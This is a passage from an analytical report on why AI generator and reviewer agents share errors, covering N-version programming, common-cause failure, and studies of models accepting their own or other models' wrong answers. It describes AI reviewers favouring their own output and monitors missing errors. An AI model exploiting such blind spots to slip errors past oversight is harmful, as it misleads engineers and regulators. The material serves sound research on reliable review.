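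All this assumes that ρ stays the same while accuracy improves. Whether it does depends on why the errors coincide in the first place.

### Unequal difficulty

Software engineers faced this question in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and comparing the results. This method, called N-version programming, stayed mostly within safety-critical work because each extra version cost about as much as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people are experimenting with multiple versions again.

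The argument for the method was that the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, both should fail on only one input in a million. The programmers did not talk to one another, so independence seemed a fair assumption.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this does not follow. They imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write to a specification. Each input has a difficulty, which is the share of these programs that fail on it. If two programs are drawn separately, the chance that both fail on a given input is its difficulty squared. Averaging over all inputs gives:

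joint failure rate = (average failure rate)² + variance of the difficulty

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict, even if the teams had no contact.

Two AI checkers with the same strengths and weaknesses might each miss an error 1% of the time on 90% of the items in a document. On the other 10%, perhaps sentences where a limit and a range share a name and a unit, each might miss an error 41% of the time. Each checker's average miss rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same error 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the time. Instead, both miss it 0.9 × (1%)² + 0.1 × (41%)², or about 1.7%, of the time, which is nearly seven times as often.

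Almost all the joint misses come from the hard items. When the first checker misses an error, there is an 82% chance that the item was hard, so the chance that the second also misses it rises from one in twenty to about one in three. The correlation in this example is 0.30, although neither checker has seen the other's work.

The correlation is zero within the hard items and within the easy ones, and appears only when the two groups are mixed. A value of ρ measured on one kind of document may therefore be wrong for another. A chapter of only hard items would have a joint miss rate of 17%. Discussing an earlier model, Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe errors whose likelihood varies with the input.

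The example also shows that the correlation ρ can change as models improve. If a better model missed a tenth as many errors of both kinds, ρ would fall to about 0.03 and the joint rate would drop a hundredfold. If it stopped missing the easy errors but did no better on the hard ones, the average miss rate would fall to 4.1%, ρ would rise to about 0.38, and the joint rate would barely move. Shared errors therefore fall mainly when models improve on hard items, and an average score does not show whether the improvement was on hard items or easy ones.

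Adding more checkers also helps less than one would expect. In a hypothetical case from Eckhardt and Lee, a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If versions of the program failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model it takes seventeen versions. A majority vote raises the failure rate on inputs where more than half of all programs fail. Similarly, if 60% of reviewers would miss a certain error, a panel of three that decides by majority misses it about 65% of the time. A panel in which any one objection stops the draft would miss it 22% of the time, but would also stop many more correct drafts.

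### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program, which had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from one specification, already cleared of ambiguities in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with one another.

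Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their output with that of a separate, heavily tested program. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 0.07% of the tests.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

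One pair of programs reached the maximum that the false-agreement formula allows. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 of those tests, so using version 20 to check version 8 would have caught none of those errors. If the two had failed independently, they would have failed together about once in every three million tests.

The errors came from ordinary misunderstandings. To find out whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four compared cosines instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. The programmers gave strikingly similar answers when asked which parts of the work had been hardest.

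About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that testing removes the faults peculiar to one programmer and leaves the common ones. If this hypothesis is right, the correlation between errors may well rise as a document or program goes through more checks. The AI equivalent would be a model that improves on the easy items but not on the hard ones.

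The experiment has limits, several of which the authors point out. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, most of the students had little professional experience, and the finding may not extend to other applications. The experiment also counted a joint failure whenever both programs were wrong, even if their answers differed and a comparison would have exposed the problem. A reviewer agent does not offer that protection, because it can accept a false statement without producing an answer of its own.

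Separate versions are still useful, although many people took the result as a reason to give up on them. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that groups of three programs from the same experiment, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. They also cite a study with professional programmers in which a second version masked about 70% of the first one's failures. A second checker can therefore be well worth having, even though its value varies from pair to pair and is far below what multiplying the two checkers' miss rates would suggest.

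A developer also cannot easily prove that a particular pair of checkers is independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Submissions do not need rates that low, but the practical advice from Littlewood and colleagues still applies, which is to measure the reliability of the pair because nobody can calculate it from the reliability of each checker.

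### Deliberately different methods

In the Eckhardt and Lee model, every programmer finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use deliberately different methods, so that each method has its own pattern of difficulty. The variance in the earlier formula then becomes a covariance:

joint failure rate = (average rate of A × average rate of B) + covariance of the two difficulties

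Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when method A tends to fail on cases that method B handles well, and the two then fail together less often than independent programs would.

If the checker from the earlier example is paired with another that also misses 5% of errors overall but has trouble with a different 10% of the items, the two together miss only 0.09% of errors. Two checkers of the same kind together miss 1.7%, and two whose misses were independent would miss 0.25%.

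A much less accurate checker can still be the better second checker. One that missed 20% of errors on every kind of item would leave a joint miss rate of 1%, lower than the 1.7% from a second copy of the checker that misses 5%. It would remain the better choice until its miss rate reached about 34%. A company that chooses a second checker by its average score could therefore choose the wrong one.

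It is hard to know in advance which methods have opposite weaknesses. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in a rather contrived comparison using data from another experiment. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. For AI reviewers, giving the same model new instructions probably adds little diversity, because it may not change which tasks are hard for the model. Repeating a calculation with conventional software seems more promising, since arithmetic errors and misread paragraphs have little in common.

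Keeping two efforts apart also has a drawback. Airbus used different versions of flight-control software on several aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because, according to Littlewood and colleagues, separation would restrict communication between its software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Preventing a reviewer agent from seeing the generator's source documents or asking about its assumptions would involve a similar trade-off.

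### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Nuclear engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. A plant has several emergency diesel generators so that it can cope if one fails. A common-cause failure defeats this precaution because a single cause disables more than one generator within the period when the plant needs them. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, published in 2018, traces the concern to the agency's 1975 reactor safety study. A common-cause failure requires both a cause and a coupling factor, which is a condition that exposes several components to that cause, such as a common maintenance procedure.

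The same underlying cause can make components fail in different ways. In one of the NRC's examples, a motor-operated valve fails because someone set a switch incorrectly, and the underlying cause is poor control of procedures. The same poor control could have led someone to install the packing wrongly on a second valve, and checking that valve's switch would not rule this out.

Plant operators have spent considerable resources trying to show that a failure was a one-off, often by testing the other components or listing differences between their parts. When the NRC assesses the failure's significance, it does not accept a successful test as proof that the shared cause is harmless. It also focuses on the organizational cause of the failure rather than on small differences in parts.

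This reasoning applies well to AI review. A generator and a reviewer from different developers have different parts, but the same badly worded paragraph can mislead both, possibly in different ways. The generator might mistake a safety limit for the top of the operating range, while the reviewer might check only that the number appears on the cited page. Catching the error in one chapter would not show that the reviewer will catch errors with the same cause in the next.

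The simplest way to put a number on common-cause failure is the beta-factor model. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, it attributes a share β of a component's failure rate to common causes and the rest to random failures. For two identical components that each fail with probability q, the chance that both fail is roughly:

P(both fail) ≈ β·q + ((1−β)·q)²

With q at 1% and β at 10%, the result is about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% that independence would give. When failures are rare, the first term makes up most of the result, so β has nearly the same effect as ρ for two equally accurate checkers. At an error rate of 1%, a β of 0.3 and a ρ of 0.3 both give about 0.3%. The NRC now uses a more detailed version, the alpha-factor model, which has separate terms for failures of two, three or more components.

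The analogy is weaker in other respects. Two pumps do the same job side by side, but a reviewer reads what the generator wrote, so the wording of a false statement can help persuade the reviewer. Pumps also wear out, and some of their failures are random. A language model's misreading is more like a design fault and tends to recur whenever the model reads the same passage. A single β for a whole submission would hide this, because the shared errors would cluster in a few kinds of statement.

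Nuclear engineers estimate common-cause failure from a database of events that plants have reported over many years. A failed pump is easy to recognize because it delivers no water when an operator starts it, but when a generator and a reviewer share an error, the log records a pass. No comparable database exists for AI-written submissions, and developers replace their models so often that figures for one generator and reviewer may be out of date before anyone has collected enough. Gorbett and colleagues measured error correlations between language models, but on short general claims, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two.

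## How often AI reviewers accept errors made by the same or another model

There is no record of errors from real submissions, so the best estimates come from laboratory tests. Researchers give a model questions with known answers, collect its wrong answers, and ask the same model or another one whether they are right. In most published tests on AI-written answers, the reviewer accepts between about 20% and 90% of the wrong answers. Much of this variation comes from the difficulty of the task and the strength of the reviewer, and some comes from which model wrote the answers.

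### A model that checks its own answers

The simplest arrangement uses one model as both generator and reviewer. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with an audit they call VeriMap. They gave five sets of medical questions to six small models that answer questions about images. Many of the questions depended on a detail, such as which side of the body showed a finding. After a model answered, the researchers showed it the image, the question and its answer in a new conversation and asked whether the answer was correct.

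On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The paper's averages imply that they accepted about 84% of their right ones. By Bayes' rule, a pass raised the odds that an answer was right by a factor of only about 1.2. An answer with an even chance of being right before the check would have about a 54% chance after passing it.

A reviewer could accept its own mistakes because it accepts most things. To rule this out, Jin and colleagues had each of six models review wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. Their analysis also accounted for some models' mistakes being more convincing to every reviewer. Even so, the odds that a reviewer accepted a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when it had written the answer itself. At those ratios, a reviewer that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78% to 93% of its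 own.

Having the reviewer solve the problem again without seeing the proposed answer made matters worse. When the original answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time. As a check, this method accepted about 90% of wrong answers. The model tended to misread the image the same way both times, and the matching readings counted as confirmation. A company could get the same false reassurance if it has the model that wrote the draft extract a temperature again and compares the result with the draft.

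The team had more success when they asked the model a narrower question. In their method, MirageCheck, the model produces a rival answer and states which visible detail would distinguish the two. A fresh copy of the model then looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and a final step determines which answer the observation supports. In a safety report, the equivalent might be to give a fresh copy the source paragraph and ask what the higher fuel temperature marks, without mentioning the draft. MirageCheck still accepted 39.5% of wrong answers on average, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method, although the paper's abstract reports a smaller improvement of 14.6 percentage points.

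False acceptance does further damage when the generator revises its work on the reviewer's advice. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds of answering, checking and revising. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the reviewer's approval. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, but stayed at 41.3% when MirageCheck replaced the plain check.

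These numbers probably overstate the problem for a company that uses a leading model on text. The six models were small by current standards, with roughly four to eight billion parameters, and they got most of the questions wrong. Medical images are also unusually hard for them. In a separate comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images than on medical ones. The own-error effect is harder to dismiss, because all six models showed it after the adjustment for difficulty.

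### Larger models and written proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on text. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to problems from recent mathematics competitions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and judged 780 wrong, including steps that relied on an earlier mistake. The researchers then had 29 models check the same solutions.

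The weaker reviewers passed nearly everything. The paper gives two different averages of each model's success on right and wrong steps, from which false acceptance rates can be calculated. Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 90% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 56% and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 21%. GPT-5 had the best overall score. In one case, an open model approved a general claim that the solution had proved for only a single value. A reviewer of a safety analysis could similarly accept a margin as general when the applicant had shown it for only one operating condition.

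Self-checking gave mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's poor result on its own work may reflect errors that were harder to spot rather than the own-error effect. Every reviewer, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, found Claude's errors easiest to catch. Pandit and colleagues did not make an adjustment like the one Jin and colleagues made, so their results cannot show whether a reviewer misses errors because they are its own or because they are hard for any reviewer to spot.

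Results also depended on how the models worked. When allowed to reason for longer, the open model gpt-oss-120B improved its balanced score on individual steps from 61 to 75 out of 100. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick runs of the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped. Gemini found the first error in a solution more reliably when asked to mark every step than when asked only to locate that error. For a submission, this would favour reading each statement slowly over making several quick passes through a chapter. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger at mathematics.

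### Preference for its own work

A model can accept its own errors because it misreads the evidence the same way when reviewing as it did when writing. It can also show self-preference, a tendency to favour its own writing over work that is as good or better.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models favor their own drafts. A model wrote a draft that broke one of its instructions, and software confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the fault. The model then accepted or rejected the edit, either as the draft's author or in a fresh conversation that didn't show who had written the draft. Across four mid-tier model families and 85 comparisons, models rejected these edits about as often in both conditions. The gap was 5.1 percentage points, which chance could explain.

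This is reassuring for rules that software can test, such as a required heading or a maximum length, but judgements of quality may be different. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the standard. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

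That comparison was with people, so it doesn't show whether a model would also prefer its own draft to another model's. The preference matters most where a reviewer agent has to choose between an AI draft and an engineer's correction, because the agent could send a good correction back.

A self-reviewer can also fail by rejecting correct answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer tested, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. Its reviews did not significantly improve accuracy after revision. A reviewer from another model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. The self-reviewer made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for the other family's model.

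The mistaken rejections did little harm, but only because the generator usually repeated its original answer. It changed its answer after three of the 18, each time from right to wrong. The sample is small, since 18 rejections at a rate of 35% imply only about 51 right answers. Still, the result suggests that the number of errors a reviewer agent flags is a poor measure of its quality. A generator that accepted every rejection from this reviewer would have finished with lower accuracy than with no review.

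### A reviewer from another model family

Running the same reviewer twice can catch defects that the first review missed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a 52.2% overlap between two reviews by the same model, meaning that about half of the defects found by either review appeared in both. But a defect that the model always misses will appear in neither review, so developers often try a different model.

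The broadest support for this approach comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, New York University, 2025), which studied 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku, general knowledge and science. Each model solved problems and then judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families.

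Lu and colleagues compared the arrangements by verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a generator gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the reviewer accepts 54 of those and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 74 accepted answers, 54 (73%) are right, so the gain over the generator's original 60% is 13 percentage points. A reviewer that accepts all 100 has a gain of zero. The measure assumes that the generator keeps trying until the reviewer accepts an answer. When the researchers ran this procedure with up to ten attempts, the actual improvement followed the predicted gain closely.

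Gains were largest when the reviewer came from another model family and smallest when a model reviewed itself. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more like their own. This held both within and between families, so a different family is only a rough guide to how different a reviewer will be.

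Training the Qwen models to reason made them much better at solving problems and at reviewing solutions from other model families, but reduced the gain from self-review. One explanation is that such models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check may add little. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

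Gorbett, Shaham and Jana found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. They had 15 open models from five families judge the same claims, including general facts, statements about short passages and the sentiment of film reviews. To compare families, they used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

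The rise came partly from an imbalance in the sample. Two families had only one model each, and these two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in cross-family pairs. Without them, false agreement with the second type of probe was 8.4% both within and between families. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the two models share a developer.

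### Why the two studies differ

The two results conflict less than they first appear to, because the studies made different comparisons. Lu and colleagues found the largest difference between a model reviewing its own work and one reviewing work from another model family. Gorbett and colleagues did not test self-review. Their baseline used two different models from the same family, which already did somewhat better than self-review in Lu and colleagues' results.

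The two studies also gave reviewers different material. In the New York study, a reviewer saw a solution written by another model and could be swayed by reasoning that resembled its own. A change of model family could reduce any such bias. That bias could not arise in the study by Gorbett and colleagues, which used fixed claims that none of the models had written.

The gains from review also depend on the task. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains on puzzles such as Sudoku, where checking a solution takes much less work than finding one, and on school and competition mathematics. Gains were smaller on questions of fact, where the reviewer needs much the same knowledge as the generator. Most of Gorbett and colleagues' claims concern questions of fact. A submission contains both types of task, and a second model would probably help more with checking a calculation than with deciding whether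 a temperature is an operating value or a safety limit.

Under the false-agreement formula, lowering the correlation reduces false agreement by a smaller percentage when error rates are high. The models in the family comparison were wrong on roughly a fifth of false claims. If two reviewers each err on 21% of items, cutting their error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement by about 16%. If each errs on only 1%, the same cut reduces it by about 27%. In percentage terms, diversity therefore helps a company with more accurate models somewhat more than Gorbett and colleagues' averages suggest, provided that those models are just as diverse.

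Different models' errors may not be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

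Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the error correlation ρ measures how often two models go wrong on the same question. If a generator and a reviewer would both misread a value, a 60% rate means that they would settle on the same wrong value in three cases out of five, and comparing their answers would not reveal the error. In the other two, the comparison would expose a problem. Random choice is also a lenient baseline, because test writers include tempting wrong answers, and some of the official answers may be wrong. But the sources of a submission also contain tempting wrong answers.

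On the first leaderboard, having the same developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect. Agreement was about five and a half points higher when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher, and it rose further when both models were accurate. The most capable models from two rival companies may therefore be less diverse than their having different developers would lead one to expect.

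Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade another's. The grading model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong whenever it had got the question wrong itself. A company that tests its generator this way could get a score that is too high.

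### Detecting shared errors without an answer key

Most ways of measuring shared errors need a list of correct answers, which nobody has for a new submission. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial substitute. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true, and show the claims separately to both models. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and the developer can count it without knowing which claim is false.

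In their worked example, two models judge 100 pairs, each made up of a true claim and a false one. Both models accept the false claim in ten pairs, so false agreement is 10%. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, which proves that false agreement is at least 6%. The check cannot detect the other four errors, because each model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers are consistent.

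For the reactor fuel, a developer could ask two reviewers separately whether the higher temperature is within the normal operating range and whether it is outside that range. If both reviewers answered yes to both questions, that would prove they shared an error. But if both have mistaken the safety limit for the top of the operating range, they will probably answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and the check would miss their error.

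With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check found 30% to 78% of the false agreement in their direct answers, depending on the dataset. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair accepted was false, and the check could prove only 2% to 11%. It works least well for models that answer consistently, which are the ones a developer would want to use. A badly written pair of claims, in which both could be true, would also produce a contradiction where there was no error.

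The researchers also trained a detector to take the claims both models had accepted and rank them by how likely they were to be shared errors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.82 on familiar kinds of claim but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. It worked just as well with the internal activity of one model as with both. A good probe of whether a claim was true scored higher, at 0.90. This suggests that money may be better spent on a more accurate reviewer than on studying how two weaker ones agree. Such probes need access to a model's internal activity, which companies that rent a model from its developer usually do not have.

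### Panels of reviewers

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) bears on whether adding eight AI reviewers helps much more than adding one. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

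To express how much the judges repeat one another, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling. If k judges have errors with the same variance and an average correlation φ between pairs, then averaging their scores reduces the variance by a factor of k/(1+(k−1)φ). Independent judges would reduce it by a factor equal to their number. The formula therefore gives the number of independent judges who would be worth as much as the panel:

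effective votes = k/(1+(k−1)φ)

Here φ is the error correlation ρ averaged over all pairs. For the nine judges it was 0.391, which gives 9/(1+8×0.391) = 9/4.128, or about 2.2 votes. Five judges with the same correlation would give almost 2. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6 votes. If φ fell to 0.2, nine judges would be worth about 3.5.

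Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 items.

| Task | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| Same task, different sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| More plausible of two explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| Better of two AI responses | 92.7% | 95.5% | 2.0 |

The majority vote did no better than the best single judge on the main task and did worse on the others, though a company needs an answer key to know which judge is best. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the number of effective votes to 1.9, perhaps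 because the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items.

On the main task, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of those errors may be matters of opinion, since the sentences were often ambiguous and people disagreed about them too. However, on the items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was still worth only about 2.7 independent votes. These were short classification tasks, so the results may be a poor guide to how models read a long report.

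A panel can still be useful when its number of effective votes is low. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon project, used seven models with three prompts each to check AI-generated labels for 12,726 products. The judges decided whether a product's description supported a stated attribute, such as its colour. Their average error correlation was 0.36, so by the formula the 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes. The majority vote was still more accurate than any single combination. Three model families with one prompt each also did better than one family with three prompts (91.8% against 89.9%).

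The panel corrected 786 of 946 wrong labels, or 83.1%. But experts examined only the cases where the panel had disagreed with the original label, so the 946 exclude errors that the panel accepted. An expert audited 400 of the cases where panel and label agreed and found 12 wrong labels. Scarinci and colleagues' weighted estimate of a 2.37% error rate among the agreed cases implies about 270 further errors. On that estimate, the panel accepted roughly 22% of all the wrong labels and corrected about 65%. That is still a useful check, and it cost only $290.50.

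The expert audited 100 labels on which all 21 combinations agreed and found no errors, a much better result than Kohli's. This is probably because the judges had the product description, which usually settled the question, whereas Kohli's sentence pairs often had no clear answer. By analogy, a panel with the right source paragraph should be better at checking a plainly stated leak rate than at judging whether a safety margin is adequate.

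### The bias towards acceptance and the minority veto

A majority vote also works poorly when every member is too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then judge one another's feedback. People had labelled each comment from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones.

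About 7.5% of the comments were invalid, and a majority vote caught 19.2% of those. Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, in which four objections out of 14 are enough to reject a comment. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

In a set of 1,000 comments with 75 invalid ones, the majority vote would catch about 14 of the invalid comments and the veto about 23. The veto would also reject about 42 valid comments, so most of its rejections would be mistaken. This may be acceptable for a safety report, since a person can look at 65 flagged statements quickly, but 52 of the 75 errors would still pass. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold, and another panel or type of document might need a different one.

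A statistical correction worked better than the veto. The researchers used human labels for five of the models to estimate how lenient each judge was, then adjusted its verdicts accordingly. This cut the largest error in estimating a generator's overall quality to 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the veto. An accurate estimate of quality could help a company decide which generator to buy, but it would not show which statements in a particular chapter are wrong.

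### Current models and long technical documents

No published study appears to measure how well reviewer agents catch errors in real regulatory submissions. The closest recent tests use scientific papers, which are also long and technical.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (November 2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93, including 22 of the 29 that the best one missed. This is stronger evidence for using several reviewers than Kohli's votes, partly because of how the results were combined. Pooling counts an error as caught if any system reports it, while a majority vote can discard a warning that only one system gives.

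Litvak did not count false alarms, which is an important gap because a list that combines every system's warnings could contain a great many. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper, so adding more reviewers may not help much when a submission leaves out a hazard.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false alarms by giving reviewers clean copies of real papers as well as copies with planted errors. Most systems had a false-alarm rate below 10%. Three leading models given the same one-sentence instruction differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found, mostly because of errors in mathematics and numbers. A better instruction alone raised the detection rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by more than 30 points, because the agent used its tools much more. A published detection rate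 is therefore of little use for judging a reviewer agent unless its developer also states the model, the instructions and the tools.

AI reviewers may miss some errors even when no information is missing. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older open models on 145 errors in manuscripts. Given only the text, the better model, Pixtral-Large, caught about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims but only about a third of the contradictory numbers. Adding the manuscripts' figures made detection worse overall. Neither model caught any reversed trends, the kind of error AutoIND made when it described a decrease as an increase.

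## Shared sources, shared instructions and repeated revision

Changing the reviewer's model does not prevent errors that come from the material both agents read. Suppose 1% of the facts in a plant's design documents are wrong, and the generator copies them into a submission of 400 statements, making four statements wrong. A reviewer agent that compares the draft with the same documents will find that all four match, and checking more carefully will only make it more likely to pass them.

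### A common document store

In the Microsoft tool at Idaho, users can upload a document once and link it to any number of drafting projects. In the test by Sinha Roy and colleagues, all the agents shared one language model and one set of reference documents. The embedding model used to search those documents was also the only validation model the deployment allowed. If nobody had uploaded the latest containment calculation, no agent could have detected that the draft contradicted it.

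Adding review stages helps little if they all use the same evidence. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents and ran a Google tool that reviews a design in five stages. The tool found 45% of the defects in about nine minutes per document. One fresh review by the same model found 50% in under two minutes. A third of the defects conflicted with requirements that the document did not contain, and both methods missed nearly all of those.

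One person could load the generator's library and another could assemble the reviewer's documents directly from the engineering records. This separation would catch a file that one of them forgot, but not an error in the file itself.

### Passages that retrieval misses

Suppose a table gives the top of the fuel's normal operating range and a paragraph elsewhere gives the higher safety limit. As at Idaho, the software that prepares the documents cannot read tables, so the generator's search returns only the paragraph, and the generator presents the safety limit as the operating value. The generator has no sign that the table exists, and neither does the reviewer, which sends a similar query to the same index, gets the same paragraph and finds the number in it.

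*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Ganguly, 2026) separates recovery from an earlier error into three steps. The search must retrieve the right source, the system must deliver the relevant passage to the model, and the model must correct its answer. A better reviewer model mainly helps with the third step.

Errors can also enter between the search and the draft. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced faults through three systems in which search agents write notes from the web and an orchestrator assembles a cited report. In one case, a search agent invented a claim and the next two agents passed it on faithfully, so a reviewer comparing the report with the notes would not have found the error.

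In Nvidia's AI-Q, the strongest of the three systems, 71% of the sampled sentences in the research notes had a fault in content or citation, compared with 4% of the snippets copied from single documents. Most faults in the final report came from the orchestrator, but about 15% came from the notes. When the orchestrator received snippets instead of notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The standard errors are about four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

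Multi-agent systems can also fail when they already contain evidence of an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines failed runs of such systems and finds a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its first visible symptom. In one of the systems, the agents left evidence against the error unused in 90% of the failed runs.

A developer can make two extractions more independent without using a second model by giving each agent different access to the source. In *EviSearch*, Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had two agents fill a table with 133 items from each of a set of clinical trial publications. Both agents used the same model, but one received the whole publication with images of every page, and the other saw only the text its searches returned. The cells on which they disagreed, plus a few that a verifier could not confirm, made up 15.6% of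 the table and held 40% of its errors. If a person corrected every error in those cells, accuracy would rise from 91.7% to 95.2%, compared with 93.0% if the person checked the same number of cells at random.

The remaining 60% of errors produced no such warning, and many were in cells that both agents had left empty. Checking those cells as well would raise accuracy to 98.0%, but a person would have to read 63% of the table. Giving the agents different access seems to expose wrong values with less human checking than missing ones.

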